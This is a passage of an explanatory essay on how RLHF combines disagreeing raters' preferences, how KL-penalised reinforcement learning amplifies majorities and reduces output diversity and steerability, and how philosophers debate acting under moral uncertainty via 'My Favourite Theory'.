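| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, pessimistic score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

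The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of a response's predicted scores. Both versions that learned a spread of scores did worse than the ordinary model when judged by their mean scores, so learning a spread did not help by itself. The improvement came from using the pessimistic score, which penalises responses that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. In the best case, this reduced the rate of harmful choices from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered helpfulness by two points.

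The method also detected that the data mixed two criteria. The share of variation in scores that came from the responses themselves, rather than from hidden context, was lower on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data than on either dataset alone. For the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 on helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

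The researchers tested the reward models but did not train an assistant with them. Half of the labels came from GPT-3.5, which agreed with the original label only 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion. For contested questions, detecting disagreement is probably more useful than the pessimism. A developer could use a wide spread to identify responses that raters disagree about, but must still decide whether the assistant should commit, blend, mix or report.

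### Why raters may misreport

Under Borda, a rater can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the example that C won, if a third of A's supporters (15% of all raters) falsely claim to prefer B to C, C loses to B by 45 to 55 instead of beating it. C's Borda count falls to 50% and B's rises to 47.5%, while A's stays at 52.5%, so A wins.

But the tactic can backfire if all of A's supporters lie. B then beats C by 85 to 15, B's count rises to 62.5%, and A's supporters end up with the response they like least. Manipulation therefore takes some knowledge of how others will vote. An ordinary rater who sees a few random pairs is unlikely to have it, but an organised group might.

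*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training as strategyproof if no rater can gain by labelling according to preferences they don't hold, and considers a weaker version that allows a small gain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its framework, training on anonymous comparisons is strategyproof when labels record only which response a rater prefers. When labels are probabilistic, a rater can gain influence by exaggerating. The strategyproofness result can't cover every way of using the scores, because the supporters of A gained by misreporting simple preferences.

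### Other ways to combine judgements

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers many alternatives to Borda. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that correspond to different voting rules, so developers can choose a rule instead of getting Borda by default.

**Nash learning** doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of rater comparisons against any other policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy commits to it, so it would always give C in the first example and D in the second. Otherwise, it mixes responses. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that this rule has the best worst-case guarantee for average value among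 methods that use one anonymous comparison per rater. Its worst-case loss is about half the lower bound for ordinary preference training.

**Proportional methods** try to give each group its share. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with two groups of almost equal size. Without a penalty restraining the policy, ordinary training and Nash learning both choose the slightly larger group's response every time. One fix would be to give each response as often as people rank it first, but comparisons don't reveal those shares. In the example that C won, 15% of raters put C first. Suppose instead that 40% rank the responses A, B, C, 5% rank them A, C, B, 15% rank them C, A, B, and 40% rank them C, B, A. Now 55% rank C first and nobody ranks B first, yet every head-to-head result is the same as before.

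Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits. The share of people who rank a response first can't exceed that response's lowest share in any head-to-head contest, which is 45% for A, 40% for B and 55% for C. Their method makes each response's probability proportional to its limit, which gives A 32%, B 29% and C 39%. A and B each get about 71% of their true share, and C gets far more than its true share.

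In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary training and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film 78% and 77% of the time but scored 0 on proportionality, measured as the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first choices. The new method won 60% of the time and scored 0.49. It also gave people less to gain from misreporting their preferences. Some loss of popularity is unavoidable, since the paper proves that no rule can guarantee proportionality and also always choose the Condorcet winner. With a small language model answering questions about favourite colours, the new method's proportionality was only 0.09, compared with 0 for direct preference optimisation, and the win rate against the original model dropped from 86% to 62%.

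**Worst-off-group methods** aim to satisfy the least satisfied group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then repeatedly adjusts the assistant to please whichever group is least satisfied. The paper also tests a single reward model on two groups of raters simulated with GPT-4. The model's accuracy on one group's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42%, which is worse than chance, when that group was outnumbered ten to one. On one dataset, assistants trained with the MaxMin method beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's, compared with 56% and 52% for ordinary training with equal groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so the differences are uncertain.

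Protecting the worst-off group doesn't always mean favouring the minority. In the Pell Grant case, if the chatbot gives grant information with probability q, the high-income group gets an average of 1 − q and the low-income group gets 10q. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at q = 1/11, so the chatbot would mention grants about 9% of the time. Low-income students value the information so much that even this makes the averages equal. The result depends entirely on comparing the two groups' scales, but in reward models trained on comparisons, a group's scale reflects how consistently it chooses, not how much it cares. *MPO* (2025) adds practical objections: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

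Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the assistant directly, giving more weight to groups with higher losses. This improved results for the worst-served groups on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. However, the method requires each rater's group and puts it in the prompt, so it mainly improves steerability. The researchers also treated each country's most popular answer as the winner, which removed disagreement within the country before training. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance.

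Collecting slightly richer data might help more than improving the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types, while one is not. A developer who knew the mix could directly pursue average value, proportionality or any other goal.

Whether to treat ratings as votes depends on why the developer asks for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence about some question, or have authority to decide how the system behaves. Voting fits the last role best. If raters are extending the designers' judgements, a dissenting label may be a mistake, and if they are providing evidence, reliable raters should count for more.

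Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without a real opinion or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

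## How reinforcement learning turns a small lead into near-certainty

Once a reward model has scored the possible responses, reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without any restraint, the model commits to one response even when raters are almost evenly split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with two responses, one of which 51% of raters prefer. An accurate reward model scores the preferred response slightly higher, and the policy with the highest average reward gives that response every time.

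In practice, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from the starting model, mainly to keep the text coherent and to stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. The penalty also helps preserve some probability for the minority's response, but this effect is very weak at common settings.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y, and r(y) for its reward. Training maximises

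J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the reverse KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and β is its weight. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise J, so the slope of J must be the same for every response. That slope is

r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β.

Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

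π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

Substituting π* back into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π*).

The first term is fixed, so maximising J means minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*. A flexible enough model can match π* exactly, whatever shape π* has. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum.

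Z cancels when we compare two responses a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β ).

The final odds are the starting odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

### How a small β amplifies a majority

The 60/40 preference for yes over no again means a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the factor is 1.5^(1/β). For a 51/49 preference the gap is only 0.04. The optimal probability of yes is as follows:

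| β | Raters 60/40, model starts at 50% yes | Raters 51/49, model starts at 50% yes | Raters 60/40, model starts at 10% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% | 87% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the starting model assigns both answers equal probability and β = 1, the policy produces each answer in proportion to how often raters prefer it. As β falls, the policy increasingly commits to the answer that more raters prefer. The first column matches the earlier figures for sampling temperature because β changes the raters' odds in the same way that temperature changes the model's. In this two-answer example, a user could undo the effect of β = 0.1 by sampling at temperature 10, but doing that with real text would produce gibberish.

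The size of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, if two responses start out equally likely and one earns a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but this rules out only literal certainty, and no user will ever see a response with odds of one in 10^43.

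### Why the starting model's leanings survive

In the published version of the same paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have often misidentified the cause of collapse. If π* itself puts nearly all its probability on one response, then more exploration, more computing power or a better optimisation algorithm will only bring the policy closer to a collapsed target.

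The target can collapse when reward gaps are large, but also when rewards are equal. In mathematics, for example, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, so the exponential factor is 1 for any pair of correct answers. If the starting model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, regardless of how strong or weak β makes the penalty.

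When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, β decides which of them matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses end up equally likely when

β = (reward gap) / (gap in the logarithms of the starting probabilities).

In the last column of the table, the model starts at 10% yes, so the break-even value is 0.41/2.20, or 0.18. Training makes the model mostly say yes below this value, but above it the model still mostly says no, although 60% of raters prefer yes.

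In a related argument about opinion, Xiao and colleagues say the policy's preference between two responses should match the raters'. They show that KL-penalised training achieves this when β = 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability, which real starting models almost never do. In the example that starts at 10% yes, a β of 0.16 would produce 60%, but another prompt would need a different value. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the starting model gives one response almost no probability and training leaves it there. This can eliminate a response that most raters like.

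To see how common this is, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 and from OPT-1.3B, another small model from Meta. In most pairs, the starting model strongly favoured one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. After ordinary training of Llama 2 at β = 1, the average KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's was 2.23. A model that always chose a response the reward model prefers only 11% of the time would have about the same divergence.

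These figures probably overstate the loss of views, however. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the lopsided pairs may result from differences in length, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to be lower for longer responses. Suppose a model generates a one-sentence "No" with probability 0.3 and each of a thousand longer texts arguing for yes with probability 0.0007. When the short text is compared with any one of the long texts, the model's preference for no appears to exceed 99%, but 70% of its responses argue for yes.

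### Why a forward KL penalty need not help

Since forward KL punishes a model for missing what the target contains, it seems natural to use it for the penalty. But the penalty compares the policy with the starting model, not with the spread of raters' opinions, so it protects whatever the starting model used to say. Changing its direction also changes the optimum, which becomes

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

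where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With 60/40 raters and an even starting model, this gives yes a probability of 89% at β = 0.1, compared with 98% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01 it gives 99%. The minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, which is an improvement, but the policy still commits as β becomes small. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their starting odds.

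GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuitions about forward KL don't apply.

One experiment compared the reverse and forward penalties on a very simple task. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2. It earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. With the ordinary reverse penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The forward penalty did not reliably preserve both numbers either.

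This result is more extreme than the formula predicts. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, and a modest preference for 1 should have stayed modest. Unless the starting model almost never produced a 2, something during training must have widened the gap.

### How a lead grows during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the KL penalty. They consider a model that chooses among outcomes using softmax scores and follows the slope of average reward in very small steps. For any two outcomes i and j, the log odds then change at the rate

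d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The probability appears as a multiplier because the model learns from its own samples. It samples common outcomes more often, so it reinforces them more.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with 0.2, and wrong answers with 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The log odds between them change at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, in favour of the likelier one. If we treat the wrong answers as a single outcome and integrate the equation, the split between the correct answers goes from 60/40 to 73/27 when wrong answers fall to 5%, and to 83/17 when they reach 1%.

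Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse unavoidable even with equal rewards. If the two correct answers were the only possible outcomes, both advantages would be zero and neither answer would gain probability. Even in the three-outcome example, the drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, and a real training run would stop long before the second answer vanished. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards their starting value, though the pull is weak at β = 0.001. The mechanism still fits the experiment with 1 and 2, because a model that is still learning the required format produces many zero-reward answers.

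Random sampling can narrow a policy further. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal training step, which finds the best new distribution close to the current one, multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. Real steps use a limited sample, so the odds can shift by chance. A model that answers yes and no equally often might train on a few of its own answers and move to 60/40 or, just as easily, to 40/60. The probability of yes is unchanged on average, but in both cases the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.97. A later step may raise it again, but Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected entropy falls with each step. This holds even if training penalizes every sampled response instead of rewarding it.

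### What one-sided training does to defaults and steerability

Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model stays steerable after training that makes it commit by default. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For example, a question about tolerance of uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

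The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, for twelve runs per setting. They trained on 1,417 questions and held out 1,536 for testing, including every question about work and family, to see whether the effects spread to new topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on the chosen answers, and also applied direct preference optimisation to GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1.

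They then measured three things on the test questions. For the default, they asked a neutral question and recorded how often the model preferred the trained side. For steerability, they told the model to answer according to one side and then the other, and counted a question only if the model complied both times. For recognition, they described each side and asked which action matched it, again requiring both answers to be right.

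Llama 3.1 gave these results, averaged over the twelve runs:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which action matches each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first default figure is 50% because each dimension has one run in each direction.)

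Defaults and steerability both changed fast, with steerability dropping to 27% after 48 training steps. On topics the models had never trained on, the final default was 99% and steerability was about 1%. The models had evidently learned a general preference for one side of the value rather than answers to particular questions.

The collapse was less complete when the models wrote in their own words. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated these responses from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. When the models weren't told which side to take, the average rating moved from 4.0 to 6.1 in the trained direction. When told to take the opposite side, the original model scored 6.3 for compliance and the final models scored 5.1. The final models almost never chose the opposing action from a pair, even when told to, but on average they still argued for it in prose when asked. Multiple-choice tests therefore exaggerate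 how much control a user would lose.

#### Weaker penalties and divided raters

The reinforcement learning runs allow a rough check of the formula for the optimum. (The β here is the inverse of the one Dierking and colleagues use.) The share of questions on which Llama 3.1 preferred the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 57% at 0.1, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02, then dipped to 86% before reaching 92% at 0.001. When the penalty was strong, the models mostly kept the original model's leanings whichever side the researchers trained them to prefer, as the break-even calculation would suggest.

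Steerability also fell faster with a weaker penalty, in both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. In free text, however, only the default depended on the penalty strength, β. Steerability declined as training went on, and the runs with the strongest penalties ended up among the least steerable, so a large β does not reliably protect steerability.

The researchers also simulated divided raters by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the default reached 93% with a 75/25 split, about the same as with unanimous raters, and 70% with a 55/45 split.

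In the 75/25 case, most of the minority's influence had disappeared before reinforcement learning began. Each question had only one label, so the reward model's training data contained no disagreement about any single question. The reward model learned to score the majority's side higher almost everywhere, including on questions where the label favoured the minority. With a 55/45 split, the reward models performed close to chance, and the typical gap between the two sides' scores was 0.01 or less. At β = 0.001, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring side by about 22,000. The lower default of 70% may therefore arise because the final model commits strongly to different sides on different questions, rather than hedging on each.

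#### How steerability came back

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may be unable to tell which answer that side favours, or it may know and still not give it. In these experiments, recognition and steerability mostly declined together, and models that failed to recognise which action matched each side rarely followed the instructions.

Training the collapsed Llama models further, only on recognition questions covering both sides, restored steerability to 95% while the default stayed at 90%, as the last column of the table shows. Compliance in free text rose above its original level, to 6.6. One-sided training had therefore not erased the ability to represent the other side, and a developer may be able to restore steerability without giving up the chosen default.

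The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt are worded similarly and practice on one may help with the other. After the extra training, seven of the twelve models put less than 20% of their probability on the two answer letters, so their multiple-choice scores compare two unlikely outputs. The other five, which kept at least half of their probability on the letters, were still 77–100% steerable. Each setting had only one training run.

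A second test, using questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US opinion, gave a weaker version of the same result. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On held-out political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two don't always change in the same direction. Training on recognition then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

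These experiments all push a model towards one side of one value, whereas developers of real assistants train for many goals at once. The near-total loss of steerability in the multiple-choice tests shows a risk of strong one-sided training, but it is not an estimate of the loss in any released assistant.

### Which stage of training loses the most variety

Models often lose most of their variety at stages of training other than reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The paper compared three 7-billion-parameter versions built from the same base model. Think was trained to reason at length before answering, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning straight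 from the base model.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
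|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. It minimises forward KL, so a model copies the spread of its examples. Only two teacher models generated Think's 2.3 million examples, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the Think model, which had already lost variety, so its 38% loss includes some recovery. Preference optimisation then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, as Instruct still had more to lose.

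RL-Zero, which had no fine-tuning, kept almost all of its diversity, and Think regained a little during a reinforcement learning stage that had no KL penalty. Both results count against the claim that maximising reward inevitably causes collapse, at least over training runs of realistic length. However, Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so the results are only weak evidence about reward models trained on raters who disagree. The preference optimisation column is more relevant to the KL-penalised optimum.

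Variety fell especially far on questions about values. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots that includes many contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. But this measure can miss disagreement, since "euthanasia should be legal" and "euthanasia should be illegal" are close in topic and wording. When Karouzos and colleagues used a different model to check for contradictions, Think's answers to the same prompt contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing several views or was incoherent.

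### When near-certainty is desirable

Suppose raters compare two answers to an arithmetic problem, and 40% of them choose the wrong one by mistake. A policy that matched the raters would be wrong 40% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, from a model equally likely to give either answer, would be wrong about 2% of the time. Amplification helps here because the minority's choices are errors, so the majority's choice is evidence of the right answer.

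On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model solved 56% on a single attempt and Think solved 93%. The base model gained another 24 points when the researchers took its most common answer out of 16, while Think gained only 0.4 because its answers already agreed. Much of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues count only correct answers, they estimate that less than 10% of the loss of variety remains on one set of programming problems, about 60% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions.

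Concentration helps only if the leading answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer tended to be the misconception.

The formula for the optimum contains only rewards and starting probabilities, so it treats a 60/40 split over euthanasia the same as a 60/40 split over arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues say a policy should match raters' preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion, so someone must decide which prompts those are.

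Strong reinforcement learning mainly stops a model from alternating between different responses to the same question. On a contested question, the response it gives almost every time may still be a balanced one. If 60% of raters prefer a balanced survey of the euthanasia debate to a plain yes, a model that starts out equally likely to give either will give the survey 98% of the time after training at β = 0.1.

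## Acting on the moral theory you find most credible

The rescuer at the flooding quarry has 60% credence in Kagan's hierarchical view and 40% in Singer's utilitarianism. The rescuer could ignore Singer's view and follow Kagan's, which recommends blocking Shaft A and saving the giraffes. My Favourite Theory is the general rule that an option is acceptable if some moral theory permits it and the agent does not have more credence in any other theory. That theory doesn't need a majority of the agent's credence.

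Edward Gracely proposed this rule in 1996, and Ted Lockhart named it in 2000. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman gave it its fullest defence in 2014, but Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) rejected it. The question of how to act under moral uncertainty is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the more permissive Jesuits allowed an action if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

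### Why follow a single theory?

The rule's main attraction is that it needs no exchange rate between theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If eight billion people each gain one unit, the total rises by eight billion and the average by one. Treating a unit of each as equal would therefore make average utilitarianism count for almost nothing in most choices, and Gustafsson finds any other rate arbitrary and even less plausible. My Favourite Theory avoids the problem because it uses only one theory at a time, so rescaling Kagan's values would not change what it recommends in the quarry.

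The rule also lets a person live by one coherent theory. Many people already think of themselves as Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. If the theory ranks options consistently, their choices will be consistent too.

A third advantage of My Favourite Theory is protection against extreme theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness averages across theories, so a theory held with 1% credence can settle a decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory. My Favourite Theory ignores such a theory unless it is the favourite. But this protection doesn't require ignoring every other theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes replacing the average with measures such as a weighted median, which a single extreme value can't pull up or down.

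### Ignoring the stakes

The standard objection to acting on the theory you find most credible, a rule called My Favourite Theory, is that it can sacrifice a great deal on one theory for a trivial gain on another. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine someone who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This person has 51% credence that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make doing nothing slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a view on which causing the harm is gravely wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should cause the harm, which MacAskill and Ord consider reckless.

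Defenders of the rule reply that the objection depends on a comparison between theories, which they reject. "Gravely" and "slightly" each describe a difference between options as measured by one theory, and nothing in either theory determines how its differences compare with the other's.

This reply is less convincing when the theories have a lot in common. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan is equally confident that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Adding up the patients' welfare gives these values:

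| Option | Chimpanzee welfare doesn't count | It counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

My Favourite Theory lets Susan give the whole vial to either patient but forbids splitting it, because neither view ranks splitting first. Yet splitting scores only one or two points below the best option on each view, while giving the whole vial to either patient means a large loss on one of them. With equal credences, splitting has the highest average score unless a unit on the first view is worth more than 48 units on the second, or less than about a twenty-fourth of one. Treating the units as equal is natural, since both views value Anne's welfare in the same way. So Susan doesn't need a precise exchange rate to see that splitting is safer, and the general difficulty of comparing theories is a weak reason to forbid it.

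### How many theories are there?

Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. Then she learns that what she took for one utilitarian theory is really two slightly different ones, and she gives each 30%. Both still require the killing, so her confidence that killing is right is still 60%. But the opposing theory now has the highest credence, at 40%, so under the same rule she should not kill.

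Gustafsson and Torpman answer by counting two theories as versions of the same one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This makes the count less arbitrary but divides credence very finely. In MacAskill and Ord's counterexample, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one that is more equal. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much more they matter, so her 98% is spread evenly over 98 versions of prioritarianism, all of which favour the more equal distribution. The rule prevents a theory from winning just because its stakes are extreme, but it still tells Tracy to follow utilitarianism, because each version of prioritarianism has less credence.

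Gustafsson replies with a dilemma. If the objection is that Tracy's choice is probably wrong, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has serious problems. If the objection is that the 98 versions should be grouped together, then there must be a better way to count theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. Gustafsson adds that a bias against prioritarianism may be justified, because needing an arbitrary weight is a flaw in a theory.

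Christian Tarsney suggests grouping theories whose values are comparable, finding the group with the most credence, and maximising expected choiceworthiness within it. MacAskill and colleagues object that if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, this rule still selects utilitarianism, with only 2% credence. That assumption seems unlikely here, because views that differ only in how much extra weight they give the worse off are among the easiest to compare. Tarsney's rule would probably handle Tracy's case well, but it relies more on such comparisons than the original rule does.

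Ties are easier to deal with. If John has equal credence in a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, and the rule permits whatever either view permits, then he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman require him, when theories tie, to follow a theory that he has not violated more recently than the others. John violated the pro-choice view on Wednesday, so on Thursday he must follow the pro-life view and may not punish himself.

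A favourite theory can also leave a tie between options. Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She is fairly confident, but not certain, that animal welfare doesn't matter morally. Her favourite theory permits both dishes, so the simple rule does too, although only eating the foie gras might be wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman's version turns to the next most credible theory, and continues down the list until a theory rules out one of the options. MacAskill and Ord accept that these changes work but make the rule much less simple.

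### My Favourite Option

Another response to the counting problem is to add up credence by option. Under My Favourite Option, an agent should choose the option most likely to be right. If Sophie has 40% credence in the theory that forbids killing and 30% in each version of utilitarianism, she should not kill under My Favourite Theory, but she should kill under My Favourite Option, because she has 60% credence that killing is right. Dividing utilitarianism into more versions would not change this. The two rules can disagree only when the leading theory has less than half of the credence or permits more than one option. In the quarry, Kagan's view has 60% of the credence and a single best option, so the rescuer should block Shaft A under both rules.

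My Favourite Option also ignores stakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its verdicts depend on how options are counted. Suppose someone has 40% credence that they may keep their money, 30% that they must give it to a hospital and 30% that they must give it to a school. If giving counts as one option, it wins with 60%. If the two gifts count as separate options, keeping the money wins with 40%.

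It can also lead a person through a series of trades to a result that every theory ranks below the starting point. MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories:

| Theory | Ursula's credence | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 33% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T2 | 33% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| T3 | 34% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

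Ursula has chosen A and is then offered B. T2 and T3 favour B, so she has 67% credence that switching is right, and she switches. When offered C, she switches again because T1 and T2 favour it. She then swaps C for A′ because T1 and T3 favour A′, which is one point worse than A on all three theories. Philosophers call this a money pump or value pump, because someone could repeat these offers and leave her worse off each time.

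Under My Favourite Theory, Ursula would avoid the value pump because she would follow T3, switching from A to B and then refusing C. MacAskill and colleagues place less weight on such cases, because someone who foresees the whole series of trades might decline the first one, and they accept that their own account can produce similar cycles. Gustafsson thinks agents should not need such foresight to avoid value pumps, and long counted immunity to them among the strengths of My Favourite Theory.

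### Doing worse by every theory's standard

In 2022 Gustafsson showed that My Favourite Theory has a similar problem when credences change. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read a new paper with a strong argument for one of them. The argument is equally likely to favour either theory and will raise credence in it to 60%. (Gustafsson's proof covers any rise of less than 25 percentage points.) The reader will then face one of two choices:

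| | Credence in T1 and T2 | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper favours T1 | 60% and 40% | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on both |
| Paper favours T2 | 40% and 60% | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on both |

In both cases the leading theory gives 5 for going up and 4 for going down, so following My Favourite Theory means going up each time.

Now consider this plan before the paper arrives, on the assumption that T1 is true. Since the paper is evidence, it is more likely to favour T1 if T1 is true. That probability is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.6. By T1's standard, always going up therefore has an expected value of

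0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,

while always going down is certain to give 4. The figures for T2 are the same by symmetry. So the reader knows in advance that following the rule is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. At no point does the calculation compare T1's units with T2's.

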